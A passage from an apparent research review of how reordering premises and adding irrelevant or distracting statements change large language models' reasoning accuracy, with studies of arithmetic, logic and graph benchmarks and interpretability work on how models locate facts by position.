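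These drops, however, overestimate how much reordering usually lowers scores. The annotators ran a program that tried one arrangement after another until a model failed, then kept that arrangement if the problem's correct answer stayed the same. GPT-4-turbo's drop of 9.1 points is evidence that harmful orders exist for some problems, but the average drop over all possible orders could be much smaller.

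R-GSM also tests whether a model can infer the order of events. To solve the reordered problem about Thomas, a reader has to work out from the phrase "while getting home" that the loss came before the spending. Chen and colleagues attribute 45% of GPT-4-turbo's new errors to overlooking this order. A list of family relations has no order of events, so R-GSM is weaker evidence about relational input than the tests with if-then rules.

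### Graphs written out as lists

Graph problems are closer to family stories, because a list of family facts is a graph written out as a sequence, and working out how Donald is related to Dorothy usually means finding a path between them. In *Can Graph Descriptive Order Affect Solving Graph Problems with LLMs?*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5-turbo lists of edges, such as (0, 1), (1, 3), (3, 5), and varied the order of the edges.

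A breadth-first list starts with all the edges of one node and then moves on to the edges of its neighbours. A depth-first list follows one path as far as it goes before turning back. These are the average accuracies over five styles of prompt:

| Task | Random order | Breadth-first | Depth-first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether two nodes are connected | 78.4% | 89.4% | 85.2% |
| Decide whether the graph has a loop | 64.5% | 72.7% | 67.9% |
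| Find the shortest path between two nodes | 30.1% | 51.3% | 45.4% |
| Find a path that visits every node once | 31.5% | 42.9% | 52.4% |
| Arrange nodes so that every arrow points forward | 46.9% | 55.4% | 63.2% |

Random order gave the worst results on every task. Lists that began with the most central nodes also beat random order, but usually by less. Ge and colleagues report the gains as relative increases, which makes them look larger. Their 12.73% improvement in detecting loops, for example, is a rise of 8.2 percentage points. Five smaller open models showed the same pattern more weakly.

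A helpful order might reveal part of the answer, since a breadth-first list can contain stretches of the shortest path. Ge and colleagues tested this by listing edges along the shortest path. With a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 67.5% for the breadth-first list. Listing edges along the longest path was no better than random order.

Ge and colleagues argue that overlap with the answer can't be the whole explanation, because accuracy stayed well below 100%. This argument is weak, since a model can fail to copy out a path for other reasons. As with if-then rules, the model did best when the input gave the steps of the solution in order.

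Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Serialization*, offer a less damning explanation of why shuffling lowers accuracy. In a sorted list, each node's outgoing edges are next to each other. In a shuffled list, the model has to search the whole list every time it needs a node's neighbours, and each search is another chance to make a mistake. On this view, accuracy may drop only because the task has become longer, not because the model treats order as meaningful.

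One study tested six models on 49 graph tasks, with ten shuffles of each graph. Shuffling did little harm when the format kept each node's neighbours together, but more when the format scattered them. Shuffling most affected small models that other researchers had trained specifically on graph problems. For example, G1-7B counted the separate parts of a graph correctly 87% of the time when the edges were sorted, but only 61% when the edges, and the two nodes within each edge, were in random order. The larger gpt-oss models, which had no such training, were more robust overall.

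### When a new order helps

Shuffling can also raise accuracy. In *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (2025), models had to work out which witnesses to believe when some contradicted others. Their scores are Matthews correlation coefficients, where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. Shuffling the statements raised GPT-4o's score by 8 points, lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's by 16 and barely changed the scores of two other models.

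In one example, GPT-4o worked through the statements from top to bottom in both versions. It reached the right answer only when Dan's statement came first and Alice's last, because the reasoning in that puzzle had to start with Dan. For a model that follows the given order, reordering can therefore hurt or help, depending on which order the experimenter happened to choose as the original.

The direction of the effect also varies between models when there are only two premises. *Generics and Default Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) tested arguments from generalisations that allow exceptions, such as "birds fly". On one type of argument, putting the more specific premise first raised Code Llama 13B's accuracy from 0% to about 80% but lowered GPT-4 Turbo's. In *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025), reversing the premises made most models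 less likely to commit fallacies common in people.

Comparing only two orders can make a model look robust or fragile by chance. Testing the graded orders that Chen and colleagues used, or a large sample of random orders, gives more information.

### Order effects in current models

Tests on newer models suggest that shuffling alone hurts strong models' performance very little on simple problems. The best-controlled figures come from *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Jiang and Zhai, 2026). Its problems use facts such as "James is in front of Andrew" to describe a line of 4 to 1,024 people, then ask whether the person at one end is in front of the person at the other.

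To separate the effect of order from other causes, the tests included some prompts sent twice without changes, some with the facts reshuffled and some with the facts reworded ("Andrew is behind James"). In the table, a changed answer is one that differs from the model's answer to the original prompt.

| Second prompt | GPT-4.1: accuracy | GPT-4.1: changed answers | GPT-5: accuracy | GPT-5: changed answers |
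|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | 93.4% | 3.6% | 95.0% | 6.3% |
| Facts reshuffled | 93.2% | 7.4% | 93.6% | 8.9% |
| Every fact reworded, same order | 84.1% | 19.8% | 82.4% | 18.6% |

For GPT-4.1, reshuffling changed about 4 more answers per 100 than resending the same prompt did, and for GPT-5 it changed about 3 more. These differences are near the limit of what the experiment could detect. Rewording the facts had a far larger effect. Neither model reasoned at length, since GPT-4.1 had to answer immediately and GPT-5 ran at its minimal reasoning setting.

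These figures are not directly comparable with the 2024 results. Jiang and Zhai listed the facts in random order in both versions, so they never compared a shuffled list with one in proof order, the comparison that showed the largest gap in the older models. A model can also answer their question without following the chain. The question is always about the two ends of the line, so a single fact placing James in front of somebody is enough to show that he is at the front.

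Models still score higher when the input order reveals the answer. An earlier version of the test listed everyone's names in the order they stood. Qwen3.5-27B, which had no special training on the task, scored 90.5% with that list and 77.3% after Jiang and Zhai shuffled the names.

Longer reasoning nearly removed the inconsistency. Jiang and Zhai gave GPT-5.4 pairs of prompts that differed in both the order and the wording of the facts, and varied how much it reasoned before answering:

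| Reasoning effort | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, reordered and reworded | Changed answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.1% | 82.6% | 20.8% |
| Low | 97.7% | 96.9% | 4.0% |
| Medium | 99.4% | 98.8% | 1.6% |
| High | 99.9% | 99.4% | 0.6% |

At high effort, order, wording and random variation together changed only 0.6% of the answers on lines of up to 1,024 people, so order can have had little effect at those lengths. With 2,048 people, accuracy at high effort fell from 94.0% on the original prompts to 65.0% on the changed ones. Order is probably not the main cause of that drop, because the original prompts were also in random order and rewording had been much more harmful than reshuffling for GPT-4.1 and GPT-5. But the experiment didn't vary order and wording separately at this length.

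Reasoning may help by letting a model rewrite the facts in a more useful order, as the scratch tokens do in Alur and colleagues' proof. The model's internal processing may still depend on order, and *Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) describes successful reasoning in models whose internal states do.

On harder problems, order still affects some models that reason at length. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) tested four open models, including GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-Next-80B. Each puzzle lists conditions such as "either Ann is on the Blue team or Bob is on the Red team", and the model must decide whether all of them can hold at once. If they can, it must also give an assignment that satisfies them.

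Es-sebbani and colleagues tested models with each puzzle's conditions in the order their program had generated them and in random order. The order made a statistically significant difference in all four families of puzzles. In one family, shuffling helped, apparently because it broke up groups of related conditions that had led the models to commit too early to a wrong structure. The study shows the effect sizes only in a graph, so it is better evidence that the effects exist than of how large they are.

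Some of the effect may also come from length limits rather than mistakes in logic. Es-sebbani and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if the model reached the length limit before finishing, which one of the four models often did. An order that makes the search longer could therefore lower accuracy even if every step is valid.

In a separate test, changing the list position of a single condition that links two halves of a puzzle had no significant effect. The researchers suggest that the models often restated the puzzle as an unordered set of conditions before trying to solve it.

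None of these studies repeats the comparison between proof order and other orders on a leading commercial model that reasons at length, and none includes the strongest models of late 2026. Chen and colleagues' puzzles would suit such a test because a program generates them and can make the proofs much longer than 12 rules.

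## Distractor tests on large language models

A distractor test compares a model's answers to a problem with and without an unneeded statement. In tests from 2023 to 2026, statements about the same people, quantities or categories as the question usually did more harm than unrelated text. Models that reason at length before answering tend to lose less accuracy than other models, but in some tests longer reasoning made mistakes more likely.

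### What a fair test needs

*Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) adds "Liz has 4 peaches" to a problem in which Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and the question is how many apples they have together. The answer is 12 with or without the added sentence. "Liz has 4 apples" would be a worse choice, because "they" could then include Liz. Researchers have to rule out this kind of ambiguity before counting a changed answer as a mistake.

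Like noise facts in family stories, a distractor could also change the answer by making the input longer or separating the sentences needed to answer. Comparing the distractor with an unrelated sentence of the same length in the same place isolates the effect of shared names or topics, and moving the distractor isolates the effect of position. Most of the studies below include only some of these controls.

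### The first arithmetic tests

Shi and colleagues built their test, GSM-IC, from 100 GSM8K arithmetic problems. They added one sentence to each problem, just before the question, and varied the sentence's topic, the name in it and the size of its number. In a problem about fairground tickets, the added sentence could be about a bus ride or a shoe size, and the person in it could be a stranger or a relative of the person in the problem.

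With step-by-step prompting, OpenAI's Codex solved 95.0% of the original problems but only 72.4% of those with an irrelevant sentence added. The added sentence caused two kinds of mistake. In one problem, Maria uses an $8 bar of soap every two months, so a year's supply costs $48. The distractor is that her neighbor buys shampoo every ten months. With one prompt, Codex used the ten months in its calculation and answered $960. With another, it ignored the ten months but counted a bar of soap for every month instead of every two.

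The drop from 95.0% is probably a little too large, because Shi and colleagues chose problems that at least one of their prompting methods had solved. Some of those successes may have been lucky, and any small edit could undo them. Comparing different distractors avoids this problem:

| Feature of the added sentence | Accuracy if present | Accuracy if absent |
|---|---|---|
| On the topic of the problem | 63.1% | 80.7% |
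| Name linked to someone in the problem | 68.3% | 76.6% |
| Number of similar size to those in the problem | 70.2% | 74.6% |

All these problems have one extra sentence in the same place, so length and position can't explain the 17.6-point gap between on-topic and off-topic sentences. The effect of names is less general, since it nearly disappeared when Codex was prompted to split each problem into smaller questions first.

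Only 6% of the original problems were solved correctly with every distractor that Shi and colleagues tried. This measure resembles worst-order accuracy and is just as strict. There were about 40 versions of each problem, so a model that failed 2% of them at random would solve every version of only 45% of the problems.

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) made the distractors harder to dismiss. They turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates with changeable names and numbers, then added statements that seem relevant but don't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but two of the models subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

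| Model | Without the added statement | With it |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 92.7% | 77.4% |
| o1-mini | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4o | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7% | 18.0% |

These drops are far larger than the variation between versions of the test, which was 2 to 5 points for each model. Critics have argued that several of the paper's other findings are not statistically significant.

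### Missing reasoning or a fair guess?

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that the models probably match patterns from their training data instead of reasoning formally. On this view, a model subtracts when it reads a phrase like "but five of them" because such phrases signal subtraction in many problems it has seen.

The opposing view is that the models made a reasonable guess about what the question meant. People normally mention things for a reason, and the philosopher Paul Grice made "Be relevant" a rule of cooperative conversation. *Pragmatic Theories Enhance Understanding of Implied Meanings in LLMs* (2025) lists this rule along with a related principle, that a listener can presume a message is worth the effort of processing. School problems rarely contain an unneeded number, so a pupil who subtracts the small kiwis may have decided that the teacher mentioned them because they matter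 to the answer.

Whether a wrong answer is a fair guess depends on the problem. One problem asks how much more ten loaves cost than ten muffins "if we plan to donate" some of each. The intended answer ignores the donation, but the "if" suggests that it matters, and both o1 models took it into account. Another asks how much Liam should pay "now", given that prices were 10% lower last year. o1-preview calculated last year's total, which is hard to defend as a fair guess because "now" rules out last year's prices.

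Mirzadeh and colleagues put eight solved versions of the same problem in the prompt, all without the distractor, and the stronger models they tested still did about as badly. This doesn't refute the fair-guess view, because a reader who has just seen eight ordinary versions could well take the new detail in the ninth to be the point of the exercise. Their other experiment is more relevant because its eight examples came from different problems and had solutions that ignored distractors. Llama 3 8B did no better with these examples, and Phi-3 did slightly worse.

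Results from GSM-IC give limited support to the view that models use distractors because it is reasonable to guess that the question-setter meant them to matter. Telling Codex to "feel free to ignore irrelevant information" raised its accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and one solved example with a distractor raised it to 76.8%. If this were the only cause of the errors, the instruction should have helped more. It also seems unlikely that anyone would guess that a neighbor's shoe size affects the price of a fairground ride.

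A drop in accuracy on these problems doesn't show that a model can't reason, because a model can choose the wrong facts and then reason correctly from them. Logic puzzles are better evidence of whether a model can reason, because their stated rules alone determine the answer.

### Noise in logical deduction

Hoppe, Ilievski and Kalo (2025), in *Investigating the Robustness of Deductive Reasoning with Large Language Models*, added noise to 520 yes-or-no questions, each testing one of nine rules of inference. They put one, two or four sentences at the start of each problem, of three kinds:

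- encyclopedic facts, such as the distance between two towns
- logic-like statements, such as "All dresses are clothes"
- tautologies, such as "True is not false"

The tests covered GPT-4o-mini and two sizes each of Gemma 2, Mistral and Llama 3.1. Each model answered directly, answered after step-by-step reasoning, or translated the problem into formal logic for a theorem prover to solve.

Noise hardly affected the first two methods, whose average accuracy stayed at 73% to 74%. Translation did about as well on clean problems but lost 4 to 11 points with noise. Logic-like statements and tautologies lowered accuracy the most, because the models tried to translate them too and often produced formulas that the prover couldn't read. For the three weakest models, the prover could read at most 37% of the translations of noisy problems. When it couldn't read a translation, the method guessed at random,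 so much of the loss came from faulty syntax rather than faulty logic. Adding more logic-like sentences kept lowering accuracy, while adding tautologies after the first did not lower it further.

The stable accuracy of 73% to 74% is weaker evidence of robustness than it looks. The correct answer was "no" for 340 of the 520 questions, so a model that always answered "no" would score 65% with any amount of noise. The prompt also included a warning that some details might be irrelevant, and two of its three worked examples contained distractions. The noise was unrelated to the problem and always came first, so it never separated the statements needed for the answer.

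Hoppe and colleagues also negated a premise, which reversed the correct answer. This lowered average accuracy by 12 to 13 points for all three methods. Part of that drop may come from the altered set having equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

### Related and unrelated distractors in reasoning models

Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, tested seven reasoning models on eleven existing benchmarks. They added a random document, a random chat history or a "hard negative", a text that a language model wrote to resemble the question without helping to answer it. These are the accuracies on BBEH-Mini, a set of difficult reasoning puzzles:

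| Model | Clean | Random document | Random chat | Hard negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.2% | 66.3% | 58.5% | 35.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 55.3% | 50.4% | 51.9% | 39.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 53.0% | 43.6% | 48.9% | 33.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 34.3% | 32.2% | 29.9% | 21.0% |

Hard negatives lowered accuracy by far the most here, but not in every test. On problems from the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, gpt-oss-120b fell from 93.0% to 90.0% with hard negatives and to about 86% with either kind of random text. DeepSeek-R1 fell from 76.0% to 41.4% with hard negatives. The AIME has only 30 problems a year, so small differences in scores mean little.

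Lee and colleagues report an overall drop of up to 80%, which exaggerates the typical effect. This figure is the relative decline in the harmonic mean of eleven scores, and a single very low score pulls a harmonic mean down sharply. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, the model with the 80% drop, scored 0.8% on one benchmark. Its ordinary average fell from 48.5% to 26.8%, a relative decline of 45%. Gemini 2.5 Pro declined by 38% on the harmonic mean and 29% on the ordinary average.

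Some of the largest drops in score were on questions about a set of documents. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84% to 33% on one such benchmark. In these tests, an invented text that resembles the right document may act as false evidence, which is a different problem from an irrelevant detail.

Arithmetic tests in Bangla gave results consistent with those from BBEH-Mini. *DAGGER* (2026) finds that the most harmful distractors give quantities for people or things related to the main one. Error rates with these distractors ranged from 46% to 94% across models, compared with 24% to 81% for distractors about a different attribute and 27% to 86% for statements with no effect. These ranges overlap a lot, so the type of distractor only partly explains the error rates. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?*, inserted distractors into synthetic arithmetic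 problems and found that they affected both the choice of reasoning path and the arithmetic, much like the two mistakes about Maria's soap.

### How many distractors it takes

In *BanglaMATH* (2025), adding two distracting details related to the problem lowered the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 by about 20%. With more than two, DeepSeek V3's accuracy fell more than Gemini's.

Two logic benchmarks from 2026 used many more distractors, and they differ in whether the distractors share terms with the needed rules. In *QMFOL*, Zheng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added up to 20 rules that share terms with the puzzle. They made some distractors by copying a needed rule and replacing one of its terms with a new one. If the proof uses "every fum is a wozz", the distractor might be "every fum is a blick", which starts from the same term but doesn't help the proof. Accuracy fell as the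 number of distractors rose, though Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort held up better than the other six models.

In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026) mixed a four-step chain of rules with up to 128 rules about unrelated entities. Only some of the sixteen open-weight models they tested did worse, and only with many distractors.

The contrast fits the idea that a distractor has to connect with the problem to do much harm, but the second test is also easier to pass without reasoning. The correct answer to all of its distractor problems was "True", so a model that always said "True" would score perfectly. The instruction-tuned models may have answered "True" by default, because they scored almost zero in another part of the study, where a contradiction among the premises made "Indeterminate" the expected answer. However, the prompt never told them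 to use "Indeterminate" for contradictions. Zheng and colleagues avoided this weakness by including problems with "True", "False" and "Unknown" answers.

The samples were also small. Islam and colleagues ran 20 trials for each number of distractors, so even a perfect score is compatible with a true accuracy of about 84%.

### Does longer reasoning help?

Reasoning models usually resist distractors better than other models. On the problems with no-effect statements, o1-preview lost 15 points and GPT-4o lost 32. In *DAGGER*, reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points, while ordinary models prompted to reason step by step lost up to 41. The reasoning models also generated about five times as much text, but they were trained differently too, so the comparison doesn't show that the longer reasoning caused the smaller losses.

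In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied the reasoning length for the same model. They used trivial questions with one to five distractors added. In a typical question, you have an apple and an orange and must say how many fruits you have. The answer is always two. The distractors were either statements full of numbers, such as probabilities, or pieces of Python code.

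The researchers compared reasoning lengths in two ways. In the controlled test, they asked for more or less reasoning. In the natural test, they sampled five answers to each question without mentioning length and ranked them from shortest to longest.

| Model | Numerical distractors, longer reasoning | Code distractors, longer reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Fell from nearly 100% to 85–90% in both tests | Fell to about 80% in the controlled test, less in the natural one |
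| DeepSeek R1 | Fell from 70% to 30% with five distractors, in the natural test only | No clear change |
| o3 | Stable in the controlled test, slight fall in the natural one | Rose in the controlled test, mixed in the natural one |

Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell when Gema and colleagues asked for longer reasoning, which is good evidence that longer reasoning can cause mistakes. The larger fall for DeepSeek R1 is weaker evidence because it appeared only when they did not set a reasoning length, and a model may produce longer reasoning when it is already going wrong. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, notes that wrong answers often come with longer reasoning than right ones, even without distractors.

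In their written reasoning, the models often considered the simple answer, then returned to the distractors and tried to use every piece of information, which suggests why they went wrong. Gema and colleagues add that considering everything "may be a desirable behavior", which is close to the fair-guess view. But the short answers show that the models could tell what the question meant, so on these problems their guesses got worse with more reasoning.

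On GSM-IC, by contrast, accuracy stayed high as reasoning got longer. When Gema and colleagues disguised trivial questions as famous paradoxes, models tried to solve the paradox. Adding distractors tended to raise accuracy in the controlled test, most clearly for o3, probably because the extra text made the paradox harder to recognize.

Lee and colleagues found that as distractors became more similar to the question, accuracy fell and the models wrote more. Longer distractors didn't lead to longer reasoning, so the models probably used the extra text to check whether similar material mattered. Adding up to ten hard negatives also made the models less certain of their wording, but that measurement doesn't show how many more answers were wrong.

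A similar pattern appears with images. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) reports that reasoning models generally mention irrelevant parts of an image more often than the models they were built from, and that such mentions are much more common in wrong answers than in right ones. A model may mention a distractor only to reject it, so a mention isn't in itself a mistake.

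### Comparison with small models

The results for the graph attention network trained on clean family stories match these most closely. Facts connected to the chain hurt it more than facts about unconnected people, just as related distractors usually hurt language models more than unrelated ones. Unlike an unconnected fact, a connected one gives either kind of model a wrong path to follow or a second path to combine with the first.

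For most of the small text models, connected facts helped instead, possibly by giving clues to gender or relations. The distractors in arithmetic tests have no such benefit, and Lee and colleagues removed any that helped with the answer. The recurrent networks that read triples failed on every type of noise. They had learned from stories in one rigid format, whereas language models have read a lot of text containing irrelevant details.

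Supporting noise, which adds a second route to the right answer, was the hardest kind of noise for most graph models trained on clean data. Most distractor tests of language models have no real equivalent, because their distractors don't add such a route.

The results for translation into logic also seem to conflict. GPT-3's translations of the cleaner CLUTRR stories held up under every kind of noise, while those in Hoppe and colleagues' test often failed. The type of noise probably explains the difference. An extra family fact has the same form as the needed ones, so a model that can translate "Michael is Donald's father" can translate it too. A tautology, however, requires a kind of formula that the rest of the problem does not.

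## What models' internal states show about order

Accuracy tests show that reordering facts or adding distractors can change a language model's answers, but they don't show what happens inside the model. A transformer represents each token (a word or part of a word) as a vector, called a hidden state, that it updates layer by layer. The model computes the first word of its answer from the hidden state of the prompt's last token, so that state is especially important. Researchers can read hidden states to see what information they contain. They can also change a state partway through the layers and check whether the answer changes, which is better evidence that the model uses the information. Both methods require access to a model's internals, so the experiments below use open models. Most of these models are small, and the texts are mostly short and generated.

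### Finding a fact by its position

Suppose a prompt states that Alice eats an apple and Bob eats a pear, then asks what Bob eats. The last token's state could identify the relevant fact by Bob's name or by its position as the second fact. Zhou (2026), in *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, argues that it is mainly the position. The hypothesis is that, at some intermediate layer,

h(C, q) = c + aₚ + ε

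Here h(C, q) is the last token's state for a list of facts C and a question q. The vector c depends only on the list, and ε is a small remainder. The important term, aₚ, is the "address" of the fact in position p and is the same for every list.

If this is right, switching from the question about Alice to the one about Bob changes the state by about a₂ − a₁, whatever names and foods the list contains. If Bob's fact comes first, the same switch should change the state in the opposite direction. Zhou tested both predictions with cosines, where 1 means the same direction and −1 means the opposite direction. For 64 new pairs of names, the average cosine between the change and the expected direction was 0.93 in Qwen2.5-7B, 0.88 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.92 in Llama-3.1-8B. Reversing the two facts gave cosines of −0.93, −0.82 and −0.85. A state that identified Bob by name would have changed in the same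 direction both times.

The averaged change is what Zhou calls an ordinal vector. The main experiment uses it to redirect a model's answer:

1. For many lists of four facts, measure how the state changes when the question moves from one position to another, such as from the first fact to the second. Average the changes for each of the twelve possible moves.
2. Take a new list, which begins "Petra eats the buckwheat" and "Freya eats the amaranth", and ask what Petra eats. Add the first-to-second vector to the last token's state once, at one layer, before the model starts its answer.
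3. Count a success only if the complete answer is "amaranth". Everything else is a failure, including garbled answers.

The vector contains no information about amaranth, which was not in the lists used for averaging. The table shows how often each model gave the intended answer in its 12,288 trials.

| Change to the state | Qwen | Gemma | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the ordinal vector | 84.1% | 53.9% | 36.2% |
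| Add a random vector of the same length | 0.01% or less | 0.01% or less | 0.01% or less |
| Replace it with the same list's state for the other question | 96.9% | 96.4% | 91.9% |

The last row shows the rough limit of what changing this one state can achieve. With the ordinal vector, Qwen comes close to that limit, but Llama reaches less than half of it. The random vectors are a weak control, since a random change would hardly ever produce one particular food. A stricter control uses vectors computed from a list of the names without the facts, and these gave the intended answer in at most 3.9% of cases.

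### Counting facts, not names or words

In simple lists, the second fact also contains the second name. To separate the two, Zhou used lists that begin "Alice and Bob eat the apple. Carol eats the pear." Carol is the third person named, but her fact is the second. In such cases, the state was closer to the address for the fact's position than to the one for the name's 99.2% of the time in Qwen and 96.2% in Gemma and Llama. Ordinal vectors chosen by counting facts produced the intended answer in 65.3%, 34.0% and 12.1% of cases, while those chosen by counting names never did. Adding filler text between the facts showed that the vectors don't measure distance in words either.

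The model still needs the name to find the position. In the earliest layers, the last token's state mostly reflects the person named in the question. In later layers it mostly reflects the position, and after that the content of the answer. Even at the layers Zhou chose for the experiments, the addresses explain only 66% of the variation between questions in Qwen, 49% in Llama and 29% in Gemma.

Facts that link two people are closer to family stories. After "Alice loves Bob", the question can be "Whom does Alice love?" or "Who loves Bob?" The internal states for such questions reflected both the fact's position and which of its two people was the answer. A model would need the same two pieces of information to use "Donald's father is Michael".

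Models seem to learn this method during training. Zhou examined versions of OLMo-2-7B saved at different stages. After 5 billion tokens, reversing the facts left the direction of the change almost the same (cosine 0.98), as it would if the model represented the question by the person's name. After 42 billion tokens, the direction had flipped (cosine −0.61), although the model still answered only half the questions correctly.

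Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, had already found similar markers of position, which they call ordering IDs. They gave Llama-3-70B short stories, such as one where Bob fills one container with beer and then Carla fills another with coffee. They also ran a version that mentioned Carla first and used new drinks, making "tea" the correct answer about Carla instead of "coffee". Then they copied the last token's state from the second run into the first.

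When they copied a state from the later layers, the model answered "tea". But when they copied one from layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer", which is wrong for both stories. The copied state seems to have meant something like "the first drink", which was beer in the original story. This is strong evidence that the model looks up the drink by its position, because searching for Carla's name would have given "coffee" and copying the answer would have given "tea". The test used only 80 stories, each with two characters, and the model had answered all of them correctly.

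### Why later facts may be harder to reach

Zhou also measured the addresses in lists of up to eight facts and found that later addresses are closer together. In eight-fact lists, the distance between the last two addresses was 44% of the distance between the first two in Qwen, 25% in Llama and 13% in Gemma.

The spacing between addresses depends on how many facts come before, not on how many follow. When Zhou cut facts from the end of a list, the earlier addresses barely moved. This makes sense for a model that reads from left to right, because it computes each address before it reaches the end of the list. Smaller and smaller steps between addresses would let the model fit any number of facts into a limited range, but the experiments don't test whether this is why the addresses crowd together.

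Crowding could cause mistakes if the model reads the fact whose address is nearest to its state. Suppose the state has a random error with standard deviation σ in every direction, and two addresses are a distance d apart. The model then picks the wrong one of the two when the error towards it is more than half that distance:

P(wrong fact) = 1 − Φ(d / 2σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the addresses are 4σ apart, the probability is 2.3%. If they are only σ apart, it is 31%.

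The editing results fit this account. Ordinal vectors worked best for facts whose addresses were far from the others, and differences in spacing explained 82% of the variation in success within models. In Qwen, moves to the first fact succeeded 82% to 95% of the time, depending on the length of the list. The average success rate over all positions fell from 76% with four facts to 34% with eight. Success was lowest towards the middle and usually rose a little at the last fact.

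Reordering could therefore make a needed fact harder to retrieve by moving it from the start of the list to a crowded position. Noise facts placed before a needed fact could do the same. If "Michael's sister is Dorothy" became the sixth fact instead of the first, the model might retrieve a neighbouring fact about Helen and George instead.

But these results come from edited states and don't show that crowding causes ordinary mistakes. Without edits, all three models answered nearly every question about four-fact lists correctly. Crowding also can't by itself explain why the language models that Chen and colleagues tested did best with rules in proof order. When a proof needs all twelve rules on a list, every order fills the same twelve positions, so some needed rule is always in a crowded position. A proof also requires finding facts in sequence, unlike Zhou's questions, which require only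 one fact.

The advantage of the first fact may not be general either. *Shared relations, specific choices* (Shu, 2026) found that internal contributions favoured the later of two facts in three small models.

### Names as a backup in long lists

In longer lists, models rely less on position. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and distinguished three ways of finding an answer. If the answer is "tea" in "Tim loves tea", the last token's state could refer to the clause's position, the clause that contains Tim, or the word "tea" itself.

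To tell these apart, they copied states between lists in which each method leads to a different answer:

| Position | Original list | Second list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |

The question about the second list is "What does Ann love?" Copying the state for this question into the original run gives "jam" if the state refers to position 2, "ale" if it refers to Ann, and "pie" if it points directly to "pie".

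With 20 clauses, position almost completely determined the answer at the start and end of the list. In the middle, it accounted for only about 20% of Gemma 2 2B's answers. Many others came from nearby positions, as would happen if the model had trouble telling neighbouring positions apart. Gur-Arieh and colleagues built a formula that combines all three methods. Its predictions had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's probabilities, where 1 is a perfect match. A formula using only position scored 0.44, less than the 0.50 for treating every clause as equally likely.

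Zhou's conclusion that models find facts by position and not by name is therefore too strong for long lists. Retrieval by name could also make a model less sensitive to order, because "the clause that contains Tim" is the same clause wherever it appears. But when Gur-Arieh and colleagues put up to 10,000 tokens of filler between the clauses, retrieval by name weakened, and the position signal almost disappeared in the first half of the list, except in the first clause. The filler mentioned no people or objects, so irrelevant text can apparently interfere with retrieval even when it contains no wrong answers.

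### Earlier text cannot use later text

The causal mask, which hides later text from each token, creates another kind of order effect. *Lost in the Prompt Order* (Ok and Lee, 2026) studied this with multiple-choice questions about a passage. On average, 21 models answered 69.3% of the questions correctly when the passage came first, but only 54.5% when it came after the question and answer options. When the passage comes last, the model processes the options before the passage, so the options' internal states can't reflect its contents.

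Two interventions support this explanation. Preventing the options from using the passage lowered accuracy to 42.5% when the passage came first. When the passage came last, replacing the options' states with those from the passage-first version raised accuracy from 54.5% to 60.5%. This recovered less than half of the gap, so the options' states in the layers Ok and Lee replaced explain only part of the effect.

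Their test moves whole parts of a prompt, but the mask also applies to facts within a list. If "Donald's father is Michael" comes before "Michael's sister is Dorothy", Dorothy's state can already include that she is the sister of Donald's father. If the facts are reversed, it can't, because the fact about Donald comes later. The model then has to connect the two facts somewhere else, such as in the last token's state.

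### The same answer from different states

A model can give the same answer for every input order even when its internal states differ. For example, a question about Bob leads to the second address when Bob's fact is second and to the first address when the facts are swapped, but the answer is "a pear" both times. States that differ between orders are therefore not in themselves a sign of faulty reasoning.

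*Order-Invariant Answers, Order-Sensitive Representations in Mathematical Reasoning* examines how this difference is related to accuracy. Its author, Tao, gave 16 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters problems made of rules such as these:

F(3) = 7, G(7) = −2, F(5) = 9, G(9) = 4

The question is what G(F(3)) equals. The answer is −2, and the two rules that start from 5 are distractors. The task had three versions, with 10 to 16 rules in total, two or three of which were needed. Each version had 100 problems, and every problem appeared in the same 50 orders.

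Tao measured how clearly a model's states separate the orders with a permutation signal-to-noise ratio. For one layer, it is

SNR = [(1/P) Σₚ ‖μₚ − μ‖²] / [(1/PT) Σₚ Σₜ ‖hₜ,ₚ − μₚ‖² + ε]

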